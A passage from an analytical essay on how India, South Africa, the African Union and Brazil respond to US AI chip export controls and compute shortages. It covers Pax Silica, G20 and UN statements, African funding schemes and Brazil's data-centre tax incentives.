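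India has joined Pax Silica, a US semiconductor alliance whose members agree to cooperate on chip design, manufacturing, research and supply chains (Roy, 2026, *India joins U.S. 'Pax Silica' semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions*). India and the United States also affirmed a "pro-innovation" approach to AI. India offers engineers, capacity to process critical minerals, and investment in data centres. Officials describe Pax Silica as a pact for economic and military security, not a trade agreement. The declaration does not appear to promise India a specific quantity of chips, an exemption from licences or a guaranteed supply.

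In June 2026 India got something closer to an assurance, though it concerned AI models rather than chips. That month the US Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Krishnan raised the matter at the second Pax Silica summit in Washington. "We can't have abrupt cutoffs," he told reporters, according to The Tribune's *US says in talks with India on Anthropic Fable model rollout*. Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off* quotes him as saying the Americans had told India that "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off".

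The assurance is fairly weak. It is oral, it comes from the Indian side's account, and it protects only the access India already has, so Washington could still refuse a new model or a new generation of chips. Helberg did not repeat it when an Indian news agency asked him about the talks. He spoke of a "gradual, measured approach" to releasing models and called the discussions too sensitive for the public. At the same summit, 35 countries signed a statement pledging to work together to expand access to computing power, according to *India Hopeful on Continued AI Access After US Assurance on Technology Cutoff* (Patel, 2026). The statement set no figure for any country.

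### India's language at summits and the UN

In multilateral forums, India talks about sharing AI widely. When it chaired the G20 in 2023, the leaders' declaration called for sharing the benefits of AI equitably and governing it in a way that favours innovation. India returned to the theme in February 2026 when it hosted the AI Impact Summit, the first of the global AI summits held in a developing country. Eighty-eight countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's New Delhi Declaration.

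Signatories of the New Delhi Declaration also took note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the charter as a voluntary framework for access to basic AI resources "while respecting national laws". US export controls are national laws, so Washington could accept the charter without changing them. Nolan criticises the declaration for avoiding the issue of computing power being concentrated in a few countries and companies. If it had confronted that issue, the United States would probably not have endorsed it, and China might not have either.

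India signed Pax Silica during the same summit. Signing is compatible with its commitment to fair access if India believes it can negotiate its own access while recommending fair access for every country. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, offered a similar reconciliation in New Delhi. He defined AI sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology", by which he meant that each country would build its own capabilities on top of American technology.

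In a September 2026 speech to the UN General Assembly, excerpted by Jahangir and Hendrix, Foreign Minister S. Jaishankar defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" through its own models and deployment plans. He also said that AI would be part of India's partnerships with the Global South. China and the BRICS leaders assert a similar right to develop AI, but in the excerpt Jaishankar does not accuse anyone of obstructing it.

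India has several reasons to avoid China's framing. It wants more American chips, and campaigning against US controls would annoy the government that can grant them. India is also China's rival, and controls that slow Chinese AI may help it catch up and attract companies that want to leave China. As a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls, India could not easily argue that all such controls are illegitimate. It does not see dependence on China as safer than dependence on the United States, since China dominates the supply of rare earths. Krishnan wants at least three or four trusted suppliers for each important technology, but Nvidia's position means that India cannot yet have that many for the most advanced AI chips.

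### Whether the bargaining worked

On a favourable reading, India got through quiet talks what it could not have got by protesting publicly. The quotas disappeared, a minister was able to announce a supply of Nvidia chips, and India now has regular meetings where it can object to sudden restrictions.

The repeal is poor evidence for this reading because every other Tier 2 country benefited equally, whether or not it had negotiated. The Commerce Department did not single out India in its stated reasons, and US companies such as Nvidia and Oracle had publicly criticised the rule. India may have added to the pressure, but its separate effect is impossible to measure. The meetings and the June assurance are easier to credit to Indian diplomacy.

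*U.S. Export Control Unpredictability* (2026), an analysis on the American law and policy site Just Security, argues that the Trump administration replaced the diffusion rule with ad hoc decisions on each licence, without published criteria. The Bureau of Industry and Security had lost a fifth of its staff in a year, and approvals that once took weeks were taking months. Trump had taken Nvidia's chief executive to Beijing to negotiate more chip sales to China, but Secretary of State Marco Rubio brought no similar offer when he visited New Delhi.

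This overstates the difficulty for ordinary chip buyers, since most shipments of AI chips to Indian companies need no licence. The delays matter more for defence technology, the article's main subject. But the broader worry about discretion is well founded. The June directive showed that Washington could restrict a technology overnight, four months after India had joined Pax Silica, and leave Indian officials to ask for an explanation. Other promises remain vague too. A US fund began a partnership with India's semiconductor programme in September 2024, but in May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that the commitments expected to follow had still not been publicly defined.

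Just Security reports that some Indian defence technology firms are writing software that can run on older or Indian-made processors, so that their work can continue if an export licence is refused. This protects smaller, specialised systems better than large models, which still need many advanced chips. The Takshashila Institution considers it highly unlikely that India will quickly learn to make such chips by itself, because India relies heavily on foreign software and machinery.

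## South Africa, the African Union and Brazil: shared and home-grown computing capacity

While India responded to the chip shortage by negotiating with Washington, South Africa, the African Union (AU) and Brazil have mostly treated it as an investment problem. They want money for data centres, facilities shared between countries, and sovereign AI, and they would need all of this regardless of US export rules. South Africa had a good opportunity to promote these goals in 2025 as the first African country to chair the G20.

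### What the G20 offered Africa

South Africa set up a G20 task force on AI, partly to coordinate AI proposals from the group's many working parties, from health to tourism. South African deputy minister Mondli Gungubele told delegates in *3rd meeting of G20 task force on AI, data, governance and innovation* that he wanted to leave behind "durable frameworks, not just declarations". He also announced a conference to connect AI projects from all 54 African countries with partners and investors.

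Gungubele had spoken of a final ministerial declaration, but when the task force met in Cape Town on 30 September, it produced only a chair's statement, which the chair issues on its own authority without committing the other participants. In the G20's *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation* (2025), the South African chair acknowledged the AI for Africa Initiative, which the AU had developed with South Africa as a "voluntary platform" for cooperation with the G20. The chair also promised, "We will promote access to computing power in African countries".

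G20 leaders (2025) adopted their own declaration in Johannesburg on 22 November. They welcomed the initiative and kept most of the chair's wording, but changed the verb, writing "We encourage the promotion of access to computing power in African countries". The chair's promise was firmer but committed nobody, while the leaders only encouraged unnamed others to promote access. They also favoured "Africa-centric sovereign AI capabilities" and voluntary contributions of money and expertise, but did not specify a sum, a number of chips or a deadline.

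President Trump's administration boycotted the summit, and Argentina opposed the declaration, according to allAfrica's *What Africa Stands to Gain from the Historic G20 Leaders' Declaration* (2025). G20 declarations have no legal force even when every member supports them, but a promise of access is worth much less without the United States, which has most of the world's computing power and controls the sale of Nvidia's best chips. The United States also took over the G20 presidency for 2026, so any follow-up within the group was left to a government that had boycotted the summit. Other members, including China, Japan and the largest European economies, could still pay for African data centres.

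Neither the leaders nor the task force's chair mentioned AI chips or export controls. The diffusion rule had been gone for months, so South Africa had less reason to raise it than in the spring. The closest thing to an objection is in the G20's *Digital Economy Working Group* (2025), another chair's statement from the day before the task force met, where the chair called for solving "non-infrastructural restrictions on access to new and emerging technologies". The passage is about internet access, and the obstacles listed next include the price of devices, poor digital skills and unstable electricity, although the phrase on its own could describe an export control.

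The leaders wanted supply chains for critical minerals to withstand "unilateral trade measures" that are inconsistent with World Trade Organization rules, but they did not say the same about chips.

Some of this resembles what China and its partners have said. The South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental body of developing countries, told the Cape Town meeting that the task force's work had "echoed" the BRICS leaders' statement on AI. The chair affirmed that jurisdictions are "entitled to develop, adopt and regulate AI", which is close to the right that the BRICS leaders claimed in July. But the chair did not accuse anyone of obstructing that right, and welcomed the US-sponsored UN resolution of 2024 alongside the Chinese-sponsored one.

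### African plans and the money behind them

African governments had set out their own programme before South Africa took it to the G20. In July 2024 AU ministers endorsed a Continental AI Strategy, which treats computing infrastructure as one of several needs, along with data and skills. In April 2025 governments meeting in Kigali adopted the Africa Declaration on AI and proposed a $60 billion fund of public, private and philanthropic money. The most prominent proposal at Kigali was about finance rather than export controls, although the US chip quotas were due to apply six weeks later.

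Supporters of the programme also worry about foreign dependence. At the AI for Africa conference in September 2025, the South Centre (2025) warned that African countries could be left without digital industries of their own and "dependent on external platforms, tools, and models". Its speaker blamed the concentration of data and compute in a few hands, and mentioned an AI for Africa Fund only as an idea that people were exploring. As of late 2026, the AI for Africa Initiative does not appear to have delivered any money or chips.

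A separate scheme, the AI 10 Billion Initiative, has a fundraising target but has also barely started. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) launched it with private partners in Nairobi in February 2026. They aim to raise $1 billion a year for a decade and say this could contribute to 25 million new jobs by 2035. In October a UNDP delegation visited the bank to help the scheme "move from launch to delivery", according to allAfrica's *African Development Bank and UNDP Advance Ai 10 Billion Initiative* (2026).

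Other proposals followed that autumn. UNDP signed a partnership with the GSMA, the mobile operators' association, and named better access to compute as a priority (Whitehead, 2026, *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI*). Akinwumi Adesina, a former president of the African Development Bank, suggested a $10 billion technology fund to anchor a wider $50 billion effort (Whitehead, 2026, *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*).

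Even the larger sums are modest by industry standards. If half of the AI 10 Billion money went on chips at about $30,000 each, a typical price for an H100, and the rest on buildings, power and staff, three years of the programme would buy about 50,000 chips for the whole continent. The diffusion rule would have allowed each of the 46 African countries in Tier 2 that many.

### The argument from minerals

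Some African leaders argue that countries supplying the raw materials for modern technology should share in the technology. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines more cobalt than any other country, as its prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, reminded the UN General Assembly in September 2026, according to allAfrica's *81e Assemblée générale de l'ONU, New York* (2026). In the same speech, she said that a few powers or companies must not monopolise the governance of AI. She also said that developing countries need both access to the technology and a part in writing the rules, as allAfrica's *À l'ONU, le continent réclame davantage de poids dans l'ordre mondial* (2026) reported.

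Suminwa Tuluka put little emphasis on the link between the two subjects. According to allAfrica's *'Peace Remains Only a Promise' for Millions in Eastern DR Congo* (2026), she discussed minerals mostly in connection with clean energy and warned about demand for "blood-stained minerals" in the rush to net-zero emissions.

South Africa also treated minerals and AI as separate subjects. President Cyril Ramaphosa told the BRICS summit in New Delhi on 13 September that "beneficiation of minerals must take place at source", meaning that producers should process their ores at home. His remarks on AI, in *Statement during session on Shaping the Future for Inclusive Global Growth*, were mainly about its dangers. He proposed that BRICS set up a mechanism for independent scientific evaluation of AI, backed by mandatory reporting of serious incidents. He also supported a Chinese plan for AI in BRICS,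 according to *Ramaphosa Backs China's Brics AI plan, warns against risks* (Patel, 2026).

South Africa's main AI request at the UN later that month was for global rules. Ambassador Mxolisi Nkosi wanted states to commit to a governance framework (Molobela, *SA calls for global guardrails on artificial intelligence at UNGA81*, 2026). Foreign Minister Ronald Lamola focused his speech on inequality (SAnews, *Inequality threatens promise of development and democracy*, 2026).

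Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, had made the minerals argument more fully at the Johannesburg summit. He said countries with large reserves could not be "mere suppliers while remaining on the sidelines of technological innovation". He thought control of "the knowledge and added value" mattered as much as ownership of the deposits (Verdélio, 2025, *Lula calls for sovereign control over critical minerals and AI*). The country's mining industry estimates that Brazil has about 10% of world reserves of critical minerals.

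Minerals are a weaker bargaining tool for obtaining chips than they appear. Most cobalt goes into batteries, and a chip contains very little metal of any kind, so a cobalt embargo would hurt carmakers long before it hurt Nvidia. A chip's value comes mainly from its design and manufacture. A country may find it easier to use its minerals to attract investment in refining or battery plants than in a data centre.

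The argument is also hard to reconcile with a general objection to export controls. Governments that want ore processed at home often restrict exports of the raw material. DR Congo halted cobalt exports in February 2025 to raise the price, and later replaced the ban with quotas. That makes it hard for the country to claim that states have no right to restrict exports, though it could still call the US chip rules unfair.

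### Brazil's speeches and its data centres

Lula has criticised the concentration of AI more sharply than South Africa's leaders have. At the UN in September 2024, he warned of a "true oligopoly of knowledge" (Lula da Silva, 2024, *Speech by President Lula at the opening*). He said a few people and companies, based in even fewer countries, were gaining unprecedented control. He asked for intergovernmental rules on AI "in which all States have a seat".

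In the same speech Lula attacked "unilateral coercive measures" in reference to Cuba, though China has applied the phrase to the AI supply chain. On AI, he criticised companies as much as governments. Lifting the chip controls would do little about an oligopoly, since it would mostly let the dominant firms sell more. Public investment or competition law would address it more directly.

In Johannesburg, Lula said that innovation starts to exclude people when a few control algorithms, data and infrastructure. He warned of "a new form of colonialism: the digital kind" and wanted the UN at the centre of the debate about governing AI. He repeated that preference at the AI summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, where he mentioned China's proposed organisation for AI cooperation and the Global Partnership on AI, which grew out of the G7 group of rich democracies. According to ANBA, a Brazilian-Arab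 news agency, he said that none of these forums "can replace the universality of the United Nations".

Brazil nonetheless signed the founding agreement of the Chinese organisation five months later. This is consistent with the speech if Brazil wants practical cooperation from the new body and global rules from the UN. Brazil now belongs to both and has not chosen between China's institutions and universal ones.

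Within Brazil, Lula's government has looked to foreign companies for much of the computing capacity. In September 2025 it proposed tax breaks for data centres, which it expected to cost 7.5 billion reais in federal revenue. In return, developers would have to reserve 10% of each centre's capacity for the domestic market, invest 2% of their equipment spending in Brazil's digital industry, use only renewable power and meet limits on water use. Ministers argued that more than 60% of Brazilian data was processed abroad because processing it domestically cost too much.

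Martins (2025), in *At UNGA, Lula Defends Democracy and Brazil's Efforts to Regulate Tech*, sees a contradiction between this policy and Lula's language of sovereignty, because the companies best placed to use the tax breaks were all foreign. She quotes Sérgio Amadeu, a Brazilian academic, who says that large technology firms have encouraged people to confuse sovereignty with keeping data inside the country. An operator can run a data centre from abroad, and a 2018 US law requires American companies to hand over data under a court order, wherever they store it.

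The criticism is fair if Brazil wants full AI sovereignty. Suppose an American cloud company put 70,000 H100-equivalents in Brazil. The 10% rule would reserve 7,000 for local customers, which would help Brazilian universities and start-ups, but the company would still own the machines and remain subject to US law. But Brazil would not have had to pay for the 70,000 chips, and the government may reasonably have preferred renting capacity now to waiting for its own.

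Martins reports that the policy's incentives were apparently also part of talks with Washington about Trump's tariffs on Brazil, after lobbying by American technology companies. If so, Brazil's dealings with the United States were closer to India's than Lula's speeches suggest.

### Export controls, money or electricity

The main factual dispute is whether US controls hold these countries back or they would be short of compute anyway. For most of Africa, the evidence points to a lack of money and electricity as the main constraint. The G20 leaders noted that more than 600 million Africans have no electricity. To run the 50,000 H100s that the diffusion rule would have allowed it, a country would need about 70 megawatts day and night, which is a large load for a weak grid.

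Speakers at a UN internet forum in June 2025 gave similar reasons. The moderator, Fabro Steibel of the Brazilian institute ITS Rio, asked about geopolitical barriers as well as technical ones. In Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025), Elena Estavillo Flores, a former Mexican regulator, says that Latin America has too little private investment and that its governments cannot make up the difference. Jason Slater, of the UN's industrial development agency, points to poor connections and a lack of skills. Ivy Lau-Schindewolf of OpenAI says that "everyone needs more" compute, including rich countries. No panellist represented an African government or Brazil's, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in selling access to its models, but the speakers' explanations fit the other evidence.

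Steibel proposed copying Gavi, the alliance that has bought vaccines for poorer countries since 2000. One group would raise the money and account for it, a second would decide what equipment to buy, and a third would share out the computing power. The Canadian official on the panel pointed out that buying together could get better prices. But it would not have solved the problem of quotas, because the diffusion rule counted chips by destination. A shared centre in Kenya would have used up Kenya's allowance even if ten neighbours relied on it.

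Announced projects give a rough idea of when the quotas would have mattered. In March 2025, while the rule was still due to take effect, the African technology group Cassava announced plans to install 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa by June. In Brazil, TikTok was planning a $10 billion data centre in the north-eastern state of Ceará. The table compares these plans and two international schemes with the rule's ordinary limit of about 50,000 H100-equivalents per country. Where only a budget is known, the chip count is an estimate based on spending half of it on chips at $30,000 each.

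| Project | Announced size | Approximate H100s | Share of one country's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian–British compute network | $10 million | 167 | 0.3% |
| Cassava in South Africa | 3,000 chips | 3,000 | 6% |
| AI 10 Billion, one year, all of Africa | $1 billion | 16,700 | 33% |
| TikTok in Brazil | $10 billion | 167,000 | 333% |

The South African project would have fitted easily within the quota of 50,000 H100s. Brazil's existing capacity was probably below the quota too. Steibel put the country's share of world computing power at 0.2%, which would equal 50,000 H100s only if the world had 25 million, and it probably had fewer in mid-2025. The TikTok estimate is probably too high, because a video company needs many ordinary servers as well as AI chips, but a project of that size could plausibly have exceeded the quota by itself.

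Critics of quotas can reply that a quota may deter investment even in a country whose current purchases are below it. Investors in data centres plan many years ahead and want room to expand, so a company may build elsewhere from the start. The country's low imports will then make the quota look harmless. American cloud companies would have had to ration their foreign capacity, and they might have put small African markets last.

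This reply is persuasive for Brazil, which has plenty of renewable electricity and was already attracting very large projects, but it is harder to apply to most African countries. In November 2026, eighteen months after Washington dropped the quotas, the African Development Bank was still warning that the continent gained little from the global AI investment boom (Whitehead 2026, *Africa Is Missing Out on the Global AI Investment Boom, AfDB Warns*). Eighteen months is a short time to plan and build a data centre, and investors may fear that the limits will return. Still, if quotas had been the main obstacle, their removal should have brought more money by now.

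The controls that survived the repeal are a more immediate problem for Brazil. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, is Chinese, so TikTok would still need a US licence to install advanced chips in Brazil. Lula met TikTok's chief executive in New York the day before his 2025 UN speech, and people who attended told BBC Brasil that the meeting covered the Ceará project. Brazil can offer land, clean power and tax breaks, but the US government can still refuse to license the best American chips for the site. An American company building next door would not face that refusal, so the rules now affect Brazil's choice of partners more than how much computing power it could attract.
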